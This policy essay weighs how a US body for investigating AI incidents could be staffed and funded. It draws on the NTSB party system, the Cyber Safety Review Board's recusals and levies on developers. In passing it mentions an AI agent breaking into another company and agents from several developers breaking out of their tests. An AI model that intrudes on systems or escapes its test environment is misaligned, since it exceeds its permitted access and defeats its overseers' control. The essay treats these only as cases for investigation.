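Borrowing industry staff saves less money than it seems to. At the vice president's salary plus benefits, three frontier researchers would cost about $1.2 million a year, or about 8% of the Chemical Safety Board's appropriation. Saving that much would be useful, but it would not justify much damage to the body's reputation.

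Companies also learn about hazards sooner when their own engineers take part in an investigation. The NTSB considers this a side benefit of its party system, because a manufacturer can start fixing a defect long before the final report. AI developers replace their models so often that a fix two months into an inquiry might be more useful than a recommendation after nine.

### How the NTSB manages interested parties

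For decades the NTSB has borrowed experts from companies with a large stake in its findings. The investigator in charge invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident, and each sends technical people to help establish the facts. NTSB's *The Party System* presents this as a way for an agency of about 400 people to stretch its resources. By law the Federal Aviation Administration is a party to every aviation case, but the NTSB chooses the other parties, and a company it leaves out cannot appeal.

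Every company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which sets out the rules. Parties may not withhold anything relevant from the agency. They may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Outside consultants are almost never welcome either, because the NTSB wants people who know the company's own equipment.

The NTSB puts the representatives into groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Each group writes its field notes together, and every member signs them before leaving the scene, adding any objections in writing. Members may not share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation without the lead investigator's permission. That restriction normally ends when fact-finding is complete, but parties may not comment publicly on the probable cause until the board has adopted its report.

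The agency's staff then analyse the facts without the parties. A company can comment on the draft factual report and propose its own findings, which go into a public file, so anyone can compare them with the board's conclusions. Only the five board members vote on the cause, according to NTSB (2024) guidance.

The NTSB can suspend or remove a party that withholds information or disrupts the work. ISHN's *Pilots association is kicked out of NTSB's plane crash investigation* describes how the agency removed a pilots' association for making a public statement about a crash without showing it to the agency first. The NTSB asked for a meeting before it would consider working with the association again. The penalty was fairly mild because the investigation was already approaching its final board meeting, and a developer with something serious to hide might willingly accept it.

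Defenders of the system told Salon (1999) that the parties' conflicts of interest balance out. The airline would prefer the cause to be a faulty part and the manufacturer would prefer it to be a pilot's mistake, so each checks the other. An AI investigation body could rely on this only in some cases. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim has its own logs and good reason to dispute the developer's account. If the incident never left the developer's systems, the developer may be the only party, and nobody else would know enough to contradict it.

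### What RAND found, and what changed

Critics in the same article doubted that the NTSB could make a party disclose damaging information. The investigation of TWA Flight 800 had given them an example. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in 1996, and investigators came to suspect flammable vapour in its centre fuel tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies that settled the question. It later emerged that the company had studied vapour combustion in the military version of the 747.

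The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned an independent study of the agency from RAND, a research institute. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They recommended strengthening the system rather than abolishing it. They were at least as worried about the agency itself, and found that poor training, equipment, facilities and control of information seriously threatened its ability to lead investigations. Flight International reported that the study called the NTSB "stretched to the limit", and "insular" because it made too little use of experts in universities and other agencies.

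An agency that lacks trained staff and good laboratories has to rely more on the parties to its investigations, and it is less likely to notice when they mislead it. An understaffed AI body that relied on borrowed researchers would have the same weakness.

In 2007, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* again listed the agency's heavy reliance on experts from companies with a stake in its investigations as a concern. Some specialists were still recommending closer ties with government laboratories and universities. The NTSB had set up a training academy by then, but Congress never appropriated the extra operating money it had authorized for the academy.

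The party system has survived largely intact. When the NTSB proposed changes to its investigation rules in 2014, the comments it had received generally supported the party process. They came from an airline association, an engine manufacturer and several unions, the kinds of organisation that serve as parties, so their support is weak evidence that the system produces accurate findings. The agency's reputation is better evidence, though it can't show how many documents like Boeing's never came to light.

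The main lesson of Flight 800 for an AI body is that a rule against withholding evidence works only if someone knows what to ask for. Staff borrowed from outside the company under investigation could help with that, but using them creates other problems.

### Steering the questions

An expert on loan could steer an inquiry away from subjects that would embarrass her employer or towards a rival's weak points. DFRLab warns that part-time board members could do either.

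The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) shows little sign of either. Senior officials assigned its cases, so the industry members had no formal power to avoid a subject. The most conspicuous omission was a review of SolarWinds, which might have embarrassed federal agencies. DFRLab notes that officials on the board also had reason to go easy on their own employers.

Dependence on a company for access had a clearer effect in 2026, when OpenAI's terms kept the outside investigators in the Hugging Face case from examining training and safeguards. None of the three was on loan from OpenAI. An industry employee on loan to a body with subpoena power could well have asked more.

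Interested parties can also influence an inquiry through the facts they select. The Congressional Research Service described the NTSB as relying on company experts for data analysis as well as fact gathering, although the agency's rules keep parties out of the analysis. Fact gathering and analysis are hard to separate in practice, because deciding which records are relevant is part of the analysis. OpenAI's first selections of transcripts left out most of the agents' activity, though nothing suggests anyone meant to mislead.

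Permanent staff can remedy this by writing the list of questions, publishing it when the case opens and accounting for every question in the final report. They should also set the rule for collecting evidence. These steps cost almost nothing, but they work only if at least one permanent employee understands the technology well enough to ask the right questions.

### Leaks and the fear of leaks

Representative Andrew Garbarino made the best-known objection to industry members in a letter to the homeland security secretary in March 2025, shortly after the department dismissed the CSRB's members. According to MeriTalk, he argued that people from industry might seek favour with CISA's director to get a seat and then investigate their competitors. Companies that had been attacked might refuse to share information voluntarily with a board of their rivals.

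The evidence for this is mixed. The board got plenty of voluntary cooperation, including from Microsoft. During the Salt Typhoon intrusions, some companies worried about CISA's link to the board, but Greene doesn't say whether the presence of competitors added to the worry. His account shows that victims hold back when they can't tell where their information will end up, but Garbarino's more specific claim, though plausible, is unproven.

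In any case, the suspicion hurt the board's bid for subpoena power. Garbarino opposed granting it while the board's conflicts of interest remained unresolved. The Department of Homeland Security had already tried to remove this obstacle with its 2023 draft law, which would have barred outside members from voting on subpoenas. An AI body that wants strong powers should expect Congress to ask who will use them.

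An actual leak could be more damaging in AI than in aviation. An aircraft manufacturer's competitors can buy its finished aircraft and take them apart, but a method for training a model may be visible only inside the company. A good researcher might need to see the method only once to be able to pass it on, without copying a file and perhaps without meaning to.

The DHS draft would have made outside members sign non-disclosure agreements and subjected them to several federal criminal laws, including one that bars officials from revealing confidential business information. Those rules would deter someone from handing over documents, but they would do much less about a researcher who returns to her company knowing which approach isn't worth trying.

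Restricting access is more effective. The body could record who opens each file and bar a secondee from a rival company from seeing training data, weights and source code. It could also require the lending company to keep the secondee off competing work for a year after the loan ends, but few companies would lend a valuable employee on that condition.

### Going back to the employer

A secondee who will return to developer A in six months has reason to avoid offending people at A. She may also hesitate to criticise practices that every developer shares, because a harsh finding about B could lead to new rules for A. These pressures can affect her judgement even if she is honest, because she may find the industry's usual excuses convincing.

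There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. The CSRB's criticism of Microsoft's security culture shows that a board with industry members can be blunt about a powerful company. But that is only one report, and at least one member from a major rival had stepped aside.

Paying secondees from the body's own budget would help, because their supervisor would then control their salary. But it would make borrowing staff less attractive, because the federal pay ceiling would apply again. It also wouldn't affect their stock. If awards worth more than a year's salary continue to vest while a secondee is away, the company that lent her is still paying most of her income. Suspending vesting during the loan would solve this, but many researchers would then turn the loan down.

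The CSRB required outside members to serve in a personal capacity, offering their own expertise and not representing their employers. The draft law would have written this requirement into statute. The rule gives an honest member a good reason to decline when her boss asks what the board is doing, and makes it improper for him to give her instructions, but her employer still decides whether she is promoted.

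### Losing people in the middle of a case

An employer can recall a secondee when a product launch runs late or the inquiry becomes uncomfortable. The CSRB lost its members halfway through the Salt Typhoon review, although the government dismissed them and their employers were not involved.

A researcher who left partway through an inquiry would be hard to replace. A full inquiry would need two machine-learning researchers for nine months. If one left after five months and the body advertised for a replacement, a 161-day hiring process would end more than a month after the report was due. The remaining researcher would have to do eight person-months of work in four months.

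The NTSB expects group members to stay until they have finished the field work and the group's factual report. An AI body could put a similar commitment into the loan agreement, with three months' notice and a named substitute from a different employer. This would protect the body if a secondee's manager wanted them back early, but it couldn't stop the secondee from resigning or a government from ending the work.

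### How recusals shrink a board

Another problem with a part-time board is that its members must withdraw from cases that involve their employers. This withdrawal, called recusal, was the CSRB's main safeguard against conflicts of interest. Outside members filed financial disclosures, and the department's career ethics lawyers decided who had to withdraw. According to CISA, recusal covered cases that examined the products of a member's employer or its competitors, and cases in which the member had a financial interest.

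Herr told the Senate that the Microsoft review was the first in which board members recused themselves. Heather Adkins, the Google executive who was the board's deputy chair, announced her recusal on the day the department announced the review. The Microsoft review was also the board's first review of a company, after one of a free software library and one of a criminal gang. Greene, who worked on the last two reviews, calls recusals frequent, although he gives no count. AI incidents nearly always involve a particular company's product, so an AI body should expect more recusals.

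An example shows how quickly industry ties reduce the number of members without a conflict. Suppose a board has 15 members, as the CSRB did at first, and five have no ties to the five frontier developers. Each of the other ten has ties to a different pair of developers, perhaps a current employer and a former one whose stock she still owns. These members cover all ten possible pairs, so each developer has ties to four of them.

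| Case | Members who step aside | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| Involves one developer | 4 | 11 |
| Involves two developers | 7 | 8 |
| Involves three developers | 9 | 6 |
| Any case, if ties to a competitor also count | 10 | 5 |

If a quorum is eight, the board could handle a case involving two developers only if none of the remaining members were absent. It could not handle a case involving three, such as a study of why agents from several companies broke out of their tests in the same summer. Under a rule as broad as the CSRB's, only five members would remain in any case, too few for a quorum, and they would be the ones who knew least about how developers train frontier models.

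The 2023 draft law would have allowed the numbers of federal and outside members to differ by at most one, so a board of 15 would have had at least seven federal officials. If the other eight members all had ties to developers and stepped aside, the seven officials would have been one short of a quorum. Even with a lower quorum, only government officials would have been left on the board in the cases where outsiders were supposed to add independence.

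Greene's proposal for temporary voting members would restore the number of voting members, but the replacements would have to come from the same small group of experts. The official who appointed them would also gain influence over the result by choosing who votes after learning the subject of the case. A list of substitutes, chosen in advance and called in a fixed order, would reduce that influence.

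Recusals should also be public. Garbarino complained that neither Congress nor the public could see how the board handled them, and DFRLab wanted it to publish its criteria. DFRLab also suggested deciding recusals separately for each stage of a case, since a member might have a conflict over the vote to open it but not over the later recommendations. Publishing each recusal with a one-line reason would take little work. It would also show how many members a board had lost to recusal, which might embarrass whoever appointed them.

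A small board of full-time members, such as the five in Senator Markey's bill, mostly avoids the problem because its members would have given up their other jobs. Only their past employment and investments would still need to be dealt with. This is a better reason to pay members than the extra hours they would work.

### Three hard cases

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a secondee from developer A investigates an incident at A. She might know the system better than anyone else on the team, and may have helped build it. She also has colleagues, stock and career prospects at the company. She should not work on that case as one of the body's investigators, however honest she is, because nobody outside the body could tell whether her loyalties had affected the findings.

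She could still take part openly as A's representative, the way a Boeing engineer might in an NTSB investigation. She could explain the logs, help restart a sealed model under supervision and correct technical errors in the draft. The team would know she spoke for A and could check what she told them. The body would need its own researcher to check her claims, so this arrangement wouldn't fill the vacancy.

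Sending the same person to investigate rival developer B is probably the worst of the three options, even though she has the right skills and no friends there to protect. She would see B's confidential methods, and her employer could gain both from what she learned and from a damaging report. B's lawyers would contest every request for evidence, with some justification. Borrowing her would save the body one salary, but it could spend months in court if B refused to hand over material voluntarily.

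She could do some useful work on B's case without seeing the evidence, such as reviewing the design of an experiment or judging whether a general claim about training is plausible, using a description that leaves out B's details. That amounts to perhaps a few days of advice per case, which hardly justifies a year-long loan.

A former employee who still owns stock in A has the easiest conflict to deal with, because he can remove it by selling the shares. Suppose he works full time for the body and holds $2 million in A's stock. A finding that lowered the share price by 5% would cost him $100,000, about half the highest ordinary federal salary. Criminal conflict-of-interest law would generally keep him off any case that affected A's value, though ethics rules exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the case.

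Someone on loan who has to sell shares in an AI developer may need a while to do it. A person with $2 million in Anthropic shares would still hold $1.1 million after the first two sales that the terms of the company's listing allow, and owners of shares in a private company may have to wait until it next arranges a sale. Until the shares are sold, the person could work on incidents at other developers only if the outcome would not noticeably affect the company whose shares they hold, which would be hard to establish in an industry with so few competitors. Full-time federal employees who have to sell for ethical reasons can often postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into approved investments, but part-time advisers can't.

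Selling his shares would not change what he thinks of his old colleagues. Federal ethics rules generally treat a former employer as a possible source of bias for one year after a person leaves. A longer wait would be more convincing, but his knowledge would become less useful because A may train several new models in that time. He could work on other developers' cases from the day he sold his shares, so a two-year ban on A's cases would be tolerable if the body had at least one other person with equivalent skills.

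### What the rules would allow

The table applies four sets of rules to these cases. The board in the Warner bill would not investigate incidents, so the entries for that bill show how its conflict clause would work if an investigation body adopted it.

| Rules | A's secondee on a case at A | A's secondee on a case at B | Former employee with A's stock on a case at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRB practice | Steps aside | Steps aside | Steps aside |
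| 2023 DHS draft | Steps aside | Steps aside if A has a financial interest | Steps aside under federal conflict law |
| Warner bill | Cannot vote if A would benefit directly | Probably can vote | Cannot vote if he would benefit directly |
| NTSB party system | Helps with facts as A's representative | No role unless A was also involved | No role as a party |

The U.S. Senate text of the Warner bill has the strongest disclosure rule. Every member would have to make relevant financial and employment relationships public and report even the appearance of a conflict, and a member who broke the policy would lose their seat. But members would have to recuse themselves only from decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". A company usually gains only indirectly when investigators criticise its rival, so the clause would probably miss that case, the most troublesome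 of the three. Extending the recusal rule to competitors' products, as the CSRB did, would fix this.

The ROOT CAUSE Act would also set rules on conflicts of interest and sensitive material, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It would require published case criteria, which Garbarino asked for in 2025. He now chairs the House committee whose Republican members introduced the bill. Press accounts do not describe the conflict rules, so it is unclear whether they would cover competitors.

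Conflict-of-interest rules cannot replace permanent staff. The body would need about 18 specialists, three for each of six skills. If it borrowed no more than one person per skill, it could lose every secondee in the same week and still have two people for each job. Borrowing two of the three machine-learning researchers would be much riskier, because if the permanent researcher resigned and the secondees' employers recalled them, nobody could check a developer's explanation. The body would therefore have to hire two of those researchers itself, and it would need the authority to pay them.

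## A worked budget and who would pay

An AI investigation body with 50 staff would probably cost $22 million to $24 million a year, if its 20 technical staff earned about as much as the vice president. That is more than one and a half times the Chemical Safety Board's appropriation and about a sixth of the NTSB's. The estimate combines figures from agency accounts with assumptions, a few of which are little better than guesses.

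### What goes into the estimate

"Technical staff" here means the 18 specialists an AI body would need plus two lead investigators.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per FTE | $341,700 | NTSB accounts, fiscal 2025 |
| Technical staff | 40% of the total | Assumed |
| Their pay and benefits | $235,000, $400,000 or $1 million each | NTSB average; vice president's salary plus benefits; a round figure somewhat below Anthropic's average |
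| Share of their time spent on cases | 71% | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Full inquiry | 8 people for 9 months | Estimated from the Hugging Face case |
| Narrow inquiry | 4.5 people for 4 months | Estimated from the Hugging Face case |
| Reading incident reports | 1.75 people | One week on each of 90 incidents a year |
| Computing for a major case | $450,000 to $1 million | Estimated, at an assumed $100 a run |
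| Secure rooms and storage | $500,000 to $2 million a year | A guess |

The 71% comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, expects each full-time employee in its main programmes to do 1,481 hours of direct work out of 2,080 paid hours a year. The rest goes to leave, holidays, training and general administration.

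No published source gives the cost of holding a developer's confidential logs or a sealed model for investigators. The guess here is based on $1.2 million, which is the NTSB's IT office spending scaled to 50 staff. The cost per FTE already covers ordinary IT, so this extra sum would pay for locked rooms and isolated machines.

### Fifty people, step by step

- 50 people at $341,700 each: $17.1 million
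- Raising pay and benefits for 20 technical staff from $235,000 to $400,000 adds $3.3 million: $20.4 million
- Raising them to $1 million instead adds $15.3 million: $32.4 million

The $400,000 figure assumes that Congress gives the body special pay authority. The $1 million figure shows what it would cost to compete with the developers' stock awards, and no federal salary comes close to it.

The federal pay cap is a serious obstacle for only about six of the 20 technical staff, so few of them would need either sum. Paying those six $400,000 and everyone else the NTSB average would bring the staff budget to $18.1 million, or $21.7 million if the six were paid $1 million each. A body that paid a few researchers extremely well would cost only slightly more than one that paid all its technical staff fairly well, though its managers might find the pay gap hard to justify to the other 14.

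The computing needed to analyse two new major cases a year would cost between $0.9 million and $2 million, and secure rooms and storage would raise that to between $1.4 million and $4 million. Adding this to the rest of the budget brings the total to between $21.8 million and $24.4 million, assuming $400,000 per technical employee.

Fitting out offices at the NTSB's $93,000 per position would add a single payment of about $4.7 million.

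### Three sizes compared

| | 15 staff | 50 staff | 150 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| Cost at the NTSB's rate | $5.1 million | $17.1 million | $51.3 million |
| With technical staff at $400,000 | $6.1 million | $20.4 million | $61.2 million |
| With technical staff at $1 million | $9.7 million | $32.4 million | $97.2 million |
| Computing and secure storage | $1.0–3.0 million | $1.4–4.0 million | $3.2–8.0 million |
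| Total at $400,000 | $7.1–9.1 million | $21.8–24.4 million | $64.4–69.2 million |
| Total at $1 million | $10.7–12.7 million | $33.8–36.4 million | $100.4–105.2 million |
| Serious investigations at once | None in full | One full and one narrow | Five full |

The computing line assumes one major case a year for the smallest body, two for the middle one and six for the largest.

The 50-person body has 20 technical staff who spend 71% of their time on cases, which equals about 14 people working on cases full time. Reading incident reports takes up the time of nearly two of them. The remaining 12.5 are just enough to run one full inquiry and one narrow one at the same time, or to start two full inquiries a year.

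A body of 15 would have the equivalent of 4.3 people for casework, or 2.5 after some of their time goes to reading reports. Even a narrow inquiry takes 4.5, so the body could barely manage one at a time, and only if another agency read the reports and nobody left. It would make more sense as a unit inside an existing agency, preparing cases for others to investigate.

The 150-person body could run five full inquiries at once and finish six or seven a year. AI developers disclosed many incidents in 2026, but it isn't clear that six a year would justify nine months of work each. A body that size would probably investigate smaller cases to keep its staff busy.

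These capacities look low compared with the Chemical Safety Board's, which had eight open cases with 42 staff, partly because the estimate assigns eight people to each full inquiry and puts only 40% of staff on investigations, compared with 62% at the NTSB. At the NTSB's share, a 50-person body would have 31 technical staff and could run two full inquiries and one narrow one at once. The extra 11 specialists would replace other employees and add only $1.8 million in pay. That is the best value in the budget, though the body would have to buy most of its administration from larger agencies, as the Chemical Safety Board does.

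### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from $23.1 million, the middle of the range for a 50-person body with technical staff at $400,000, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on the yearly total |
|---|---|
| 150 staff instead of 50 | +$43.7 million |
| 15 staff instead of 50 | −$15.0 million |
| $1 million for all 20 technical staff | +$12.0 million |
| $1,000 per model run instead of $100, with computing and storage at the top of their range | +$12.1 million |
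| Overheads per person 50% above the NTSB's | +$2.7 million |

The number of staff affects the total cost most, and Congress can choose it. Pay and the price of a model run are harder to plan for, because nobody will know either until the body starts recruiting and running experiments. In the worst case, the two affect the total about equally, but discussion of the cost of AI expertise is nearly always about salaries.

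The cost of runs is also easier to control. The law could require a developer to run the investigators' experiments on its own machines at its own expense, much as OpenAI gave the Hugging Face team free use of its models. That would remove most computing costs from the public budget. Investigators would then have to rely on the developer's equipment, so they would need money to repeat a few crucial runs elsewhere to check the results.

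### Where the money could come from

| Source | Who pays | Who decides the amount | Example and legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Taxpayers | Congress and the president, every year | NTSB, under a yearly spending act |
| Levy | Developers | Depends on the law | Audit regulator, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act; Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under a 2019 nuclear energy law |
| Reserve | Taxpayers, in advance | Congress, when it fills the fund | NTSB emergency fund, a separate account |
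| Company-paid auditors | Each developer | The developer and its auditor, by contract | Illinois's 2026 AI law; the proposed FRONTIER Act |

### Annual appropriations

Congress funds the NTSB through a sentence in a yearly spending act, so Congress can control the agency closely. For example, the wording the NTSB proposed for fiscal 2027 limits its spending on official receptions to $1,000.

No developer could withhold this money, but a president could propose ending it, as President Trump has repeatedly done with the Chemical Safety Board, so far without success. Developers could also lobby the few legislators who write the relevant bill.

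An appropriation can be cut, but it is more likely to stagnate than to disappear. Since fiscal 2000, the NTSB's appropriation has fallen by more than 1% only once, in 2013, when an across-the-board cut reduced it by 5%. It was $110.4 million in each of fiscal years 2018, 2019 and 2020. Three flat years would amount to a substantial cut for a body that has to hire researchers while their salaries are rising.

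### A levy on developers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the board charge a yearly support fee no greater than its recoverable expenses. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve both the budget and the fee (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). The 2026 budget is $362.1 million and the fee raises $306 million, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Public companies pay $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

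The board's staff are not federal employees, so the General Schedule doesn't apply to them. Personnel will cost $272.9 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The PCAOB expects to have 817 staff by the end of the year, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. That is about $334,000 per employee, 42% more than the NTSB's average. An AI body set up the same way could pay most of its specialists adequately without asking Congress for special permission.

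The levy has given the PCAOB much less protection from politics. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026), the board's members proposed cutting their own salaries by 20%, but the SEC approved a budget that cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The whole budget fell by 9.4%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut, which the SEC has yet to approve. If the SEC approves it, the budget will have shrunk by 12% in two years, a steeper decline than any the NTSB has had since 2000.

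Federal budget disputes affect the PCAOB too. The White House budget office decided that automatic spending cuts apply to it, so the board had to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, which it can use the next year. When the government shut down in the autumn of 2025, the SEC responded late to the board's budget proposal.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets about the same share of its budget from fees. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires it to collect approximately all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In fiscal 2026 that meant $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget. Most of the fee revenue came from annual fees, including $5.554 million for each of 95 operating reactors. The commission also charges $337 an hour for services such as licensing reviews and inspections.

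A flat yearly fee avoids the problems that hourly charges would cause for an AI investigation body. A full inquiry takes 72 person-months, or about 8,900 working hours, so a developer charged by the hour would receive a bill for around $3 million. The bill would look like a fine and give companies another reason not to report incidents, and any case that ran long would raise suspicions that the body needed the income.

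Congress still sets the nuclear commission's budget, which determines its fees. The fiscal 2026 fee rule took effect on 17 August, six weeks before the fiscal year ended. The commission could wait that long because Congress had appropriated its money in January. A body funded only by fees would need savings or a loan to get through its first year.

The fees also did not shield the commission from the staff cuts that hit other agencies. It expected to lose about 121 full-time-equivalent staff from its direct work in fiscal 2026, mainly through a government-wide resignation scheme and other voluntary departures. The hourly rate it charged companies rose by 6% because its overheads were spread over fewer people.

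If five large developers split a levy for a $20 million AI body equally, each would pay $4 million. That is less than the yearly fee for one reactor. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic pays its employees $4 million in about five hours.

Equal shares would be simple but perhaps unfair to the smallest of the five. Under a levy divided by revenue, a company that earned 40% of the total would pay $8 million, and one that earned 5% would pay $1 million. The law would also have to define who pays. The Federal Communications Commission collects more than $400 million a year from phone companies, cable operators, broadcasters and others, and it recently declined to extend the fees to online television services such as YouTube TV, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Spend About $400 Million to Fund Agency in Fiscal 2026* (2026). A threshold based on revenue or computing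 power would last longer than a list of five named AI developers, which would soon be out of date.

King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins's objection that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. He is right, and AI developers would make the same complaint about a levy on them. The nuclear law has a sensible answer, a ceiling on fees. As far as practicable, a reactor's annual fee may not exceed the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, currently $6.537 million. A similar ceiling would stop an AI body from raising its own income at will.

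A more serious worry is that there are so few developers. One reactor's fee is about 0.6% of the nuclear commission's budget, but each of five developers would supply 20% of the AI body's. If one of them went to court and refused to pay, the missing $4 million would equal the pay and benefits of ten technical staff. The PCAOB has an extra safeguard because its support fee falls on audited companies and brokers, while it inspects the accounting firms. An AI levy would fall on the companies under investigation. The Treasury would have to advance the money and collect the debt, with a penalty for late payment. The communications commission's penalty is 25%, which would add $1 million to a $4 million bill.

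A levy on the industry protects taxpayers better than it protects the body's independence. But it has a political advantage over an appropriation, because a president could not justify closing the body to save taxpayers money when closing it would save the Treasury almost nothing.

### A reserve for a large case

The NTSB has a separate emergency fund of almost exactly $2 million, which doesn't expire at the end of the year. Since 2000 it has drawn on the fund for only one accident, the crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York in 2001. The extraordinary costs came to about $359,000 after adjustments, and Congress replaced that amount in 2004. The agency requested no additional money for the fund for fiscal 2027.

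The NTSB has used its reserve account only once in 25 years because its regular budget is large enough to cover an expensive crash investigation. A $20 million AI body would have much less room. If model runs cost $1,000 each, the computing for one difficult case could reach $6.4 million, almost a third of the body's annual budget. Without a reserve, the body would have to stop other work or ask Congress for extra money while the developer's lobbyists opposed the request.

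A $2 million reserve like the NTSB's would cover two additional major AI cases at the high estimate of $1 million each, but less than a third of the $6.4 million case. A reserve of about $6 million would be safer. It should pay only for computing, outside specialists and secure storage, because experienced investigators can't be hired quickly. The law should also bar using the reserve to close the body, because the administration's 2026 plan for the Chemical Safety Board would have used the board's emergency fund to close it.

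### Auditors whom the developers pay

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It covers companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety.

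The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create a similar national system and override the state's version. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending would need a yearly independent audit. The largest, probably about five companies, would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess them continuously. The bill would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it gives the Commerce Department no money and no subpoena power to investigate them. Like the other bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

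Company-paid auditors cost taxpayers almost nothing, and developers can pay salaries that attract good people. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Laws can forbid auditors to own shares in their clients or accept fees that depend on the result. Even then, an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. American financial auditing worked this way when Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Congress created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, and the PCAOB now costs around $350 million a year. If AI auditing grows into an industry of any size, it will need an inspector too, so the saving may not last.

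Company-paid auditors could reduce an investigation body's workload but could not replace the body. Defenders of company-paid auditing can argue that auditors would check every large developer each year, which a body of 50 would have no time to do. An auditor who checked that a company kept complete logs would also make the next investigation much cheaper. But the Illinois audit tests compliance with a law, and a company can comply with every rule and still have an incident that nobody understands.

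### Splitting the bill

An AI investigation body could combine these sources. Congress could appropriate the $20.4 million for staff and overheads, so that no investigator's salary came from a company under investigation. A levy on developers could raise up to $4 million a year for computing and secure storage, plus $2 million a year for the reserve until it reached $6 million. Five developers would then each pay at most $1.2 million a year while the reserve was filling and $800,000 a year afterwards.

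The disadvantage is that closing the body would still save the Treasury $20.4 million a year. Someone more worried about a hostile president than about the developers would prefer to fund everything by levy. The record so far favours appropriations for salaries, because Congress has kept the Chemical Safety Board open through every attempt to close it, while the SEC has cut the PCAOB's budget despite its levy.
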